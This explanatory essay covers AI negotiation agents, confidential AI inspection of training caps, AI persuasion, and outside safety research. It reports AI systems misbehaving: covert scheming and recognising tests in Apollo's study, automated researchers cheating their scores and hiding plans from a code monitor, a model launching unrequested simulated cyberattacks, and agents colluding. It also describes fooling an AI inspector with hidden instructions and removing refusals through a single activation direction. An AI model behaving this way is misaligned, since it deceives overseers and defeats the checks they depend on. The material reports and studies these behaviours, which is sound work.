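Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded real goods on people's behalf. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

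The company also ran three other versions of the market, only for comparison. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. When Opus sold an item, it got $2.68 more on average than Haiku did for the same item, and when it bought one, it paid $2.45 less. Both differences are about an eighth of the average price, and both came at the other party's expense. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, which did not necessarily hurt anyone.

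The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and they were trading with colleagues, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere. In simulated consumer markets, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than they would have in a negotiation between two strong agents.

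Better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. But instructions seem to matter when people work hard on them. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), competitors repeatedly refined their agents' instructions over about 120,000 negotiations, and warmth, dominance and planning all affected how well the agents did. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a study by Imas and colleagues, which also found that results varied more when people wrote instructions for AI agents than when they negotiated with each other directly.

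An agent can't represent someone well if it doesn't know what they want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel where agents exchanged books, each agent chatted with its owner for five minutes and then ranked ten books. Its ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and most of the lost value came from what they didn't know about their owners. Alder's agent would likewise need to know the company's real plans and fears, which Alder would be very reluctant to give to a system that talks to Birch.

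Alder and Birch would each presumably use their own best model. The laboratory with the stronger model would have the stronger negotiator, and the other might sign a bad deal without realising it. Agents can also collude, as groups of Claude agents did in experiments described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). A neutral system from an outsider would be fairer if both laboratories could test it first, though the developer of its underlying model might not be neutral.

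### Catching a cheat without learning secrets

Once Alder and Birch have signed, each could check the other's training run with an AI inspector of the kind that Forethought proposes. An inspection of Birch might go like this:

1. The laboratories agree on one question, such as whether Birch has exceeded the cap, and on the answers the inspector may give.
2. Experts from both sides examine the inspector's software and seal a copy.
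3. The inspector runs on an isolated computer at Birch, where it reads the training records, code and chip purchases.
4. It sends Alder only the agreed answer, and the two laboratories wipe the computer together.

A human inspector can't be made to forget Birch's secrets, as an AI inspector can. But even an AI inspector's yes-or-no answers can each reveal a little about the records. Twenty answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so the laboratories should agree on the questions before the inspection begins.

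The inspector's main weakness is that it has access only to what Birch provides. Birch could forge the records, or hide instructions in a document that make the model give the wrong answer. Anthropic warns that people could attack trading agents in this way, and a frontier laboratory would be far better at it than an ordinary seller. Alder therefore needs physical evidence as well.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups the possible verification methods into those on the chips, those that use equipment outside the chips, and those that rely on people. For instance, verifiers could use sensors to estimate how much computing Birch has done from signals such as its chips' power use. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and Birch has 100,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Running continuously, the chips would reach the cap in about 29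 days. If they have been busy for only ten days, Birch can't have exceeded the cap with them.

Busy chips might be serving customers rather than training a model. Network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips, could help distinguish the two, since training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange huge amounts of data. An inspector could also re-run parts of the work that Birch says it did. Birch would save the state of its model at regular intervals, and the inspector would choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results. If 2% of the intervals were false, 100 random checks would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one.

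None of these checks would find a data centre that Birch hadn't declared. To find one, Alder would need to trace chip sales or hear from a whistleblower.

Inspections, purchase records and protection for whistleblowers could start now because they need no new technology. Sensors and network taps are familiar equipment, but their readings would have to stay accurate even if a laboratory tried to falsify them. Re-running calculations is hard because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, and an inspector has to tell those differences from cheating. Security features built into chips would probably take longest, since it takes years for new designs to replace the chips that laboratories already own.

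The AI inspector is unproven. Forethought is excited about systems of this kind but says only that language models can "in principle" prove things without disclosing them. An outsider could test an inspector with a contest in which one team hides a forbidden training run on a small cluster and the other uses the inspector to look for it.

#### How reliable must the verifier be?

An imperfect verifier can still deter cheating. Suppose that if it catches Alder cheating, Birch abandons the cap and both laboratories race, which is worth 1 to Alder. If the probability of catching Alder is p, cheating is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, on average. Keeping the cap is worth 3, so Alder does better by keeping it whenever p is above one-third.

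If the verifier sometimes makes false accusations, it has to catch cheating more often. With a 10% chance that it wrongly accuses Alder and ends the deal, keeping the cap is worth only 2.8 to Alder, and p has to be above 40%. The payoff from cheating matters much more. If a secret training run could put Alder far enough ahead to be worth 10 instead of 4, a verifier without false alarms would have to catch it more than 78% of the time. A method that is good enough for today's models might therefore fail close to superintelligence, when cheating could gain the most.

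The verifier's speed also matters. If the secret run takes three months and the verifier needs six to detect it, Birch finds out too late to respond.

### From volunteers to rivals

In the Habermas Machine experiments, the group's statement had no consequences for anyone, so people had little reason to lie about their opinions. Alder has a good reason to lie, because it may get a higher cap if it tells a neutral negotiator that a low one would be ruinous. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that people may exaggerate if a system considers how strongly they feel. The Habermas Machine reduces this problem by using rankings, but a company that understood how the system counted them could still rank its options dishonestly.

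The experiments also left out much of what makes real agreements hard to keep. Anthropic's employees swapped their goods soon after making the deals, whereas Alder and Birch would be tempted to cheat every day the cap lasted. A volunteer can change her mind by ticking a different box, but a company's head may have to persuade a board and investors, and a diplomat may have to persuade a legislature.

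The test most like a conflict between states took place during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used language models and a bridging algorithm, the approach behind Community Notes. Between April and July 2024, they produced joint statements that at least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with. This is impressive during a war, but all the participants already worked for peace, and some of their statements were demands to world leaders, who had not taken part.

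## Could these tools make the transition more dangerous?

Tools for reasoning and agreement can do harm by failing, but also by working well for the wrong people. For example, a system that can find common ground between Israelis and Palestinians during a war could also help two companies agree to fix prices.

### Who benefits first?

Suppose the two laboratories, Alder and Birch, secretly agree to hide accidents from the government. Such agreements tend to fail because either laboratory can break its word and the other can't sue. An AI inspector that read both laboratories' messages could assure each that the other was keeping quiet.

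*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines collusion as several parties breaking the rules together to gain at others' expense. Collusion is easier when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Frontier laboratories are few and deal with each other often, and the inspector would let them see each other's actions. It could also let members of a crime ring or people planning a coup monitor each other.

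AI could well help small groups cooperate before it helps whole societies, though it may eventually do both. Five executives already know each other and can pay for all the computing power their negotiations need, while millions of citizens would first have to discover that they want the same thing. A tool that turns computing power into better decisions gives the biggest advantage to those with the most computing power, unlike phones and email services, which are the same for billionaires as for everyone else. A company could simulate its lobbying campaign 100,000 times while a citizens' group simulates its response ten times. One commenter feared that an authoritarian government might get the best strategic advice first and use it to entrench itself without the public learning that the tool existed.

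Supporters reply that people left out of a secret deal have a strong reason to stop it. Suppose five companies would each gain $1 billion by fixing prices, and 50 million customers would each lose $120. The customers would lose $6 billion in total and the companies would gain $5 billion, so the customers could afford to outspend them. But the customers would have to know about the deal, and most people won't spend many evenings fighting it to save $120. Coordination tools could make it easier for them to organise, if they have the tools by the time the deal is made.

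It is also often easier to check whether a proposed deal concentrates power than to design one that doesn't. This helps defenders when the deal is public, but plotters can hide a deal or disguise its purpose.

Developers could therefore start with tools that work in the open and serve large groups, such as software that helps a public meeting find common ground. They could also design confidential inspections so that the public knows which questions the inspector answers, even if it never sees the records. Complete openness is also dangerous, because a system that holds information about what everybody wants would be very useful for surveillance. Supporters admit that they don't yet know how best to prevent both surveillance and secret collusion.

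### Can a tool inform people without manipulating them?

A tool that corrects people's mistakes may use much the same methods as one that spreads propaganda. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

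| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

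AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

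In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of this persuasive effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes, the median length of the policy conversations, debating politics with an AI. But a minister might consult her AI adviser every day, and the researchers did not test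 whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that making AI more persuasive often makes it less accurate. The study tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. But with the instruction to use facts and evidence, only 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

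The false claims themselves may not have helped. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only about 2.5 percentage points.

This is mildly good news for the engineer, because her adviser may not need to lie to change minds. But its users may not notice if it lies, so she would have to check its claims or pay someone else to. She could also make it write short, slow replies. That would probably make it less persuasive, but participants who talked to the slower AI also felt they had learned less.

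Safeguards on the largest models wouldn't stop a determined propagandist. In the 2025 study, the researchers had a small, freely available model write 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, which matched a version of GPT-4o, although the second model was built from GPT-4o. Equal access wouldn't remove the danger either, because developers can decide which positions their models will argue for.

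### What if nobody can check the answers?

The developer of an AI adviser on consciousness or justice may never find out whether its answers were right. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls the danger "epistemic misalignment", which happens when powerful tools lead people away from the truth and nobody notices.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a philosophical question. Ninety are sound but slightly unsatisfying, and people rate them 7 out of 10. The other ten are wrong but elegant, and people rate them 9. Training that rewarded only the top-rated answers would reward only wrong ones, so with more training the model would be wrong more often even as its users became more satisfied.

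If developers ask other AI systems to judge the answers, they then have to check the judges. An error rate of 8% would fall to 1% in three generations if each generation of AI judges removed half of the errors it inherited, but would rise to 27% if each generation added half as many errors again. Developers need some independent way of recognising errors to know which is happening.

A misaligned AI that wanted power could choose to mislead people only where they couldn't check its work. One supporter of coordination tools suggests running several older, weaker models alongside the main one and investigating any disagreement, since weaker models are less able to scheme. This could work well for a contract or an inspection. It is less useful in philosophy, where the older models may share the newer one's mistakes and people can't tell from a disagreement which model is right.

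#### How much risk would remain?

Wei Dai thinks people can be justifiably confident of avoiding this kind of error only if they solve what he calls metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophy is and how anyone makes progress in it. He thinks they might still "get lucky" without solving it, and that they have been lucky so far, because cultures good at technology have tended to be good at philosophy too. His main example is England, which produced both the Industrial Revolution and analytic philosophy, though more than a century apart.

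He gives two reasons why this luck may not last. Philosophy may have helped technology mainly through a few lasting contributions, such as logic and the philosophy of science, that engineers can now use without doing more philosophy. AI's abilities are also more uneven than people's, so a system could be excellent at engineering and poor at philosophy.

One of the Forethought article's authors replied that people could take steps that each help a little, and that with some luck these might be enough. Wei Dai asked how much risk would remain. The author gave no figure, but doubted that even a very long pause in AI development would make the risk very low, because so many things influence how well a society reasons. The author also thought that solving metaphilosophy wouldn't be enough, since people might not care about doing philosophy well. Wei Dai answered that people would find it easier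 to care once they understood what philosophy was, as had happened with mathematics and science.

Wei Dai also wanted articles like Forethought's to say plainly that some danger remains. Otherwise the head of an AI company might read a list of promising projects and decide it was safe to push ahead. The author thought this unlikely, since nobody who reads an article about a few climate policies expects them to solve climate change. But most readers already know roughly how serious climate change is, and far fewer know about this problem. Wei Dai's argument is stronger, and the warning he wants would take only a sentence or two.

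Until there is a better way to check such answers, the engineer could ask her adviser only questions that later events will settle. That would exclude some of the most important questions, such as whether AI systems can suffer.

### Could people keep trusting the wrong tool?

Forethought also warns of "trust lock-in", in which people trust a tool more than it deserves and rely on it so heavily that better tools cannot replace it. An early, mediocre fact-checker could become the standard, then recommend itself and disparage its rivals. Its answers could also end up in the training data of later models, which would repeat its mistakes.

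People already protect false beliefs in similar ways. Cults often make members live together and cut off relatives who question the group. In the past, keeping a whole society misinformed required many willing helpers, and people gradually learned to distrust the propaganda. Forethought fears that AI could do the helpers' work and change what people read and hear faster than they can adapt.

In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) asks whether AI systems that rationalise bad beliefs might outmatch those that offer good ones. He suggests that much of this lock-in could happen within about 30 years. He labels the piece speculative fiction, and it doesn't show that this danger is likely. GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, but people who choose their own AI may choose one that agrees with them.

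Users may also lose the habit of thinking for themselves. In Ming's pilot, more than half of the forecasters with AI mostly adopted its answer, though the pilot did not test whether their own skills declined. Relying on others is often sensible because some of them have checked the claim and would object if it were false. Hardly anyone has checked for themselves that the Earth goes round the Sun, for example. If everybody relied on the same AI, there might be nobody left to check its answers and object to its errors.

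In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden recommends being open about how AI systems reach their conclusions and censoring the research they produce as little as possible. Outsiders could help by testing the tools in public, which costs less than building them and gives richer developers a reason to make their own tools honest.

The risk of lock-in complicates the advice to start early, because early use can entrench a poor tool as easily as a good one. Supporters reply that some tool will gain a first-mover advantage anyway, and that it would be worse if everyone who worried about lock-in stayed out. This argument supports releasing the engineer's adviser only if it is better than the tool that would otherwise have won, and she is not well placed to judge that impartially.

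### Would better reasoning speed up AI?

Much of good research is working out what the problem is, what people already know about it, and what follows, and a good adviser needs the same skills. One commenter on Forethought's work therefore worried that improving AI's reasoning in general might increase its other abilities just as much, but doubted that the trade-off had to be quite that bad. Goldhaber's plan for advisers who warn against an intelligence explosion met a similar objection.

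Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that applications with little connection to making AI more capable, such as automated negotiation, would probably have a very small net effect on the pace of AI progress. They might speed it up by attracting investment or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Automating research in one field could have a larger effect, since the methods might help automate research in others. For such projects, the appendix compares the benefit of having the application sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if AI progress were slower.

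Suppose a tool would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and each extra month of preparation would lower it by 0.4 points. If building the tool brought superintelligence forward by two weeks, the lost preparation would raise the risk by about 0.2 points, and the tool would still be worth building. If it brought superintelligence forward by two months, the lost preparation would raise the risk by 0.8 points, and the tool would do more harm than good.

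Forethought doesn't estimate these quantities, so the engineer can learn from the appendix what to compare but not which side is larger. The commenter's objection is strongest against projects that make models reason better about everything, and weak against a tool that traces a quotation to its source or lets two companies exchange offers. Forecasting is somewhere in between, because training a model on thousands of questions about oil prices and elections might improve only its forecasts, or might teach it to weigh evidence in general.

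AI labs already spend far more on improving general reasoning than any outsider could, so one engineer working on it is unlikely to speed up progress much. This limits both the harm and the good she could do.

### Which harms depend on outsiders?

Many of these harms would occur even if outsiders built nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Companies have commercial reasons to train models on what users like, win users' trust early and improve general reasoning. Rich organisations will have more computing power in any case.

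Outsiders add most to the danger when they work on applications that the market rewards poorly, such as confidential inspection, because that is where they have the most counterfactual impact. If outsiders made confidential inspection available three years sooner, honest parties could make better agreements during those years, but conspirators could also check on each other more effectively.

Publishing data can do harm in the same way. The 2026 persuasion study released its measurements but withheld most of its transcripts, partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on conversations labeled with how much each had changed a person's mind. An engineer who published a similar dataset to help people detect manipulation might give propagandists material they could not easily collect themselves.

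Outsiders with good reputations can also lead people to trust a bad tool. A minister who distrusts a company's AI adviser might trust the same model when a nonprofit offers it. If the model is subtly wrong about superintelligence, the nonprofit will have helped bad advice reach a minister who would otherwise have ignored it.

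## What can technical researchers outside the laboratories achieve?

The engineer could avoid many of these dangers by leaving the forecasting adviser to others and doing alignment research. But a technical result also has to get through several steps before it makes the transition safer:

1. Somebody finds a method that makes a model safer.
2. The method also works on frontier models.
3. A laboratory uses it.
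4. The risk of catastrophe falls.

Evaluations skip the second step when testers examine a frontier model directly, but they help only if somebody with power acts on the results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer has a 50% chance of finding a method that works on small public models. Such a method has a 40% chance of working on frontier models too, and if it does, there is a 20% chance that a laboratory uses it. Its use would lower the risk by two percentage points. The expected reduction is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 2, or 0.08 of a percentage point. An insider who is no better at research, but who can test ideas on frontier models from the start and knows whom to persuade, might raise the 40% to 80% and the 20% to 60%. Her expected reduction would be 0.48 of a percentage point, six times as much.

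### How large is the insiders' advantage?

One defender of outside work guesses that insiders at a laboratory that takes the danger seriously are 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risk from that laboratory's own models. Nobody has measured this ratio, but the defender bases the guess on insiders' access to unpublished data, better models and more computing power, and on their influence over which safety techniques the laboratory adopts.

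Outsiders often reply, correctly, that every laboratory can use their results, but laboratories publish a lot of safety research too. The same defender guesses that the difficulty of sharing work done inside a laboratory reduces its value by only about 20%. On that guess, a result is only 25% more useful if it is produced outside, which doesn't make up for even a threefold disadvantage.

The 20% may be too low for embarrassing findings. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. He says this affected which projects people were willing to start. Transformer also reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more access than academics. An engineer with a job offer should therefore ask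 what she would be allowed to use and publish.

The ratio also compares people's output, not their counterfactual impact. Suppose the engineer would produce ten units of useful research a year inside a laboratory and one outside, but the laboratory would otherwise hire someone who produced 9.5. She would add only half a unit by taking the job, so she would do more good outside. But if the person she displaced would do outside work almost as well as she could, she would do more good by taking the job.

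The gap will probably grow as AI does more of the research, since insiders tend to get the best models first. The defender guesses that outsiders as a group now do about twice as much good as the leading laboratory, but will do only half as much in the critical period before superintelligence. Some will have joined laboratories by then, and only insiders will be able to do much of the remaining work, such as assigning research tasks to AI systems. This is a reason for outsiders to do their technical work soon.

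Even at a responsible laboratory, outsiders might do some jobs better:

- They could do conceptual work that AI is bad at, where the insiders' better models help least.
- They could produce training data, for instance by recording their own discussions of strategy for a model to learn from.
- A small, secure organisation could do sensitive research that might leak from a large company.
- They could repeat a laboratory's experiments to check that nobody, human or AI, had sabotaged them.

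The defender calls the last idea rather far-fetched for a responsible laboratory, but takes it more seriously when a few worried employees distrust their company.

### Who would use the work?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes five situations that differ in how much governments and the leading laboratory are willing to do about the risk of misaligned AI. He calls them Plans A to E. The table pairs each with technical work that outsiders could do.

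| Plan | Situation | Work for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement mostly ends the race and allows a long slowdown, perhaps ten years | Develop ways to verify the agreement and help check American laboratories |
| B | The US government treats a longer lead for American companies as a top security priority, which leaves one to three years for safety work | Audit models, assess risks and check what laboratories tell the government |
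| C | The leading laboratory will spend its lead on safety, with little help from government | Supply conceptual work and data, or join the laboratory |
| D | The leading laboratory does little by default but employs a few people who care | Give those people cheap, finished methods, or join them |
| E | The leading laboratory employs nobody who takes the danger seriously | Collect evidence that might persuade others to restrain it |

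Neutral auditors would matter most in Plan B. A government could hardly rely on a laboratory to assess itself or a rival. In Plan A, the United States and China would be unlikely to trust the same group of outsiders, but outsiders could still act for the American side without favouring any of its companies. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, also called Plan A, people outside the companies would be able to understand how AI models are trained, which would remove part of the insiders' advantage.

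The case for outsiders doing research that they hand over to a laboratory is strongest under Plan D. The defender of outside work imagines 10 to 30 safety-minded employees who control about 3% of the laboratory's computing power. Implementing safety techniques would leave them little time to invent any. *Ten people on the inside* recommends preparing for this by developing techniques that work on a low budget and doing research that the leading laboratory can import. Even under Plan D, the defender thinks most outsiders would probably do more good by joining the small group.

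In Plan E, the laboratory might adopt a safety technique if it also made models better or cheaper. But an outsider would have to be better at improving models than the laboratory, which has more money, and the laboratory would then use its models to build more powerful ones that the technique might not work on.

The defender also divides up the reasons why outsiders matter: about a third of the total is influencing, slowing or reducing the risk from laboratories in the Plan D situation, about a tenth is the same work in Plan E, 9% is acting as neutral third parties, and 4% is reducing the risk from responsible laboratories. The defender admits that these percentages are mostly intuition, so they show only which situations one person considers important. They also cover legal challenges, public campaigns and other nontechnical work, so they give the engineer only limited support for choosing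 alignment research.

Outside researchers can't know in advance who will be willing to listen to them. One way to prepare is to specialise in a topic rather than in one kind of work. Someone who understands why models give bad advice, for example, could develop better training, publish embarrassing examples, or help a government choose a model.

### What has outside work changed so far?

Apollo Research, a nonprofit, worked with OpenAI to study scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that all three companies' models took covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about general rules against scheming before acting.

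Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that deliberative alignment greatly reduces covert actions without eliminating them, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A LessWrong summary reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations.

This second problem could make the result much less reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained model recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, but acted covertly in 4% of the rest. Its measured rate of covert action would be 0.4%, while its rate in real use could be 4%.

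Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, explained in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that the researchers added the new training to models already in ChatGPT. Apollo could not have done this alone, because outsiders can't retrain those models in this way without OpenAI's help. OpenAI later published updated test results with GPT-5, so it kept measuring the behaviour. Those results are weaker evidence that OpenAI used the new training in its products, and nobody has shown that the risk of catastrophe fell.

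#### Methods from public models

Outsiders can sometimes manage without such help. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues, most of whom worked outside the frontier laboratories, studied models that anyone can download. They found that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one pattern in its internal activity. Removing the pattern makes the model comply, and strengthening it makes the model refuse more.

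Two years later, AI systems working as researchers in an Anthropic study used edits based on this finding to make a small model harder to trick. But people who want to misuse AI can also use the finding to remove a public model's refusals.

Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2023, has had much wider use. It trains a model on pairs of answers by making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, without first building a separate model to score them. Meta used it to train Llama 3, which is clear evidence that a large AI company will adopt an outside method. But the method is a simple way to make models more useful, so its success is weak evidence of whether companies would adopt a safety method that lost them customers or took up their time.

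#### Measurements of frontier models

The nonprofit METR has influenced how people inside and outside the laboratories describe AI progress. It gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 it had reported a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

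METR can test released models much as a customer would, but it needs the developer's permission to test unreleased ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the trend in METR's measurements to suggest that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. A laboratory therefore relies on an outsider's measurements in its forecasts, though this does not show that the measurements change how it trains or releases its models.

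The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers also count as outsiders, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before release with the model's cyberattack safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches targets by corrupting software they rely on.

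Few outsiders could get that kind of access. AISI's findings became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, so publication can't have affected the initial release. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but even if it did, that doesn't show that it changed anything because of them.

Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, may be a better example of outsiders changing what laboratories do. Academics, hobbyists, AISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI kept finding new ones, and laboratories put more effort into preventing them. Anyone with an account could take part. One defender of outside work suggests that breaking models from outside may have improved their robustness about as much as working on it inside a laboratory. But companies also wanted to avoid embarrassment, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from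 outsiders.

### What happens when AI does the research?

Much of this research consists of proposing a method, training a model and checking the result, which AI can increasingly do by itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, covers ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five AI researchers built with Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

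Each AI researcher read a survey of earlier work, chose a method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. It then trained a small public model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip, and a separate system scored the model. The AI researchers could build on one another's results, but they could not see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

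Each method was tested on three to five tests. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance the method closed. They combined these shares into a score using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This stopped the AI researchers from doing well by improving on only the easiest tests.

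According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test that the AI researchers had not been told about. The methods selected for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, though these were small by frontier standards.

#### The comparison with human researchers

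Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The participants averaged 2.5 years of experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team implemented and tested. On all seven problems, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the AI researchers took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

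AI was also much cheaper. The team paid people $150 an hour, while each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that trained the models. At those rates, five AI researchers working for 6.4 hours each cost about $128, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200.

The contest was unfair to the humans, as Anthropic acknowledges. They couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, while the AI researchers could do so repeatedly. A human idea that damaged a model's general abilities scored zero, even if a small change would have fixed it. Only four of the seven problems had a human idea that avoided such damage and scored above zero.

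The best AI method was also the best of about 150, and the top score tends to owe more to luck when more methods are tried. If every method really closed 50% of the gap and chance typically moved scores by five points, the luckiest of 150 methods would score about 63%, and the luckiest of six about 56%.

The size of AI's advantage also depends on which human result it is compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that AI closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. But AI's best method was only 20% better than the best human idea for that problem. The larger difference is less surprising because it compares a repeated search with a typical first attempt.

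The most worrying result for human researchers may be that their ideas gave the AI no measurable advantage. Chen and colleagues began 30 new runs with one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the AI chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. However, the AI had read the same published research in both groups, so the experiment does not show that AI could do without earlier human work.

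#### Does it work on frontier models?

An earlier study gives reason for caution about larger models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. This stands in for the problem of people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

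Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the AI researchers reached 0.97 after five more days. The AI researchers' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks they had not worked on, but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems it uses to train its products, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic warns that automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

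The August study had more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

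This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 spent those 60 hours trying to do well on that audit, while Anthropic's normal training has to prepare a model for much more. The audit covered only the ten chosen problems, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment also required an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which outsiders could not have obtained on their own.

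If such small datasets work more generally, the few safety-minded employees in Plan D could use them to apply a fix without asking for much computing power. But an AI model inside the laboratory might find the fix before an outsider does.

#### Can people trust the automated researchers?

A monitor checked 1,601 attempts by the AI researchers and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In others, it imitated the format of the tests or hid a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed its code. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem.

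The monitor could read the AI researchers' reasoning, where they often described what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but a future model might hide its intentions better. An AI's honest mistake would be harder to catch if it were on a question that people can't check either. Chen and colleagues cite *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026), which argues that automated research is most dangerous on such questions.

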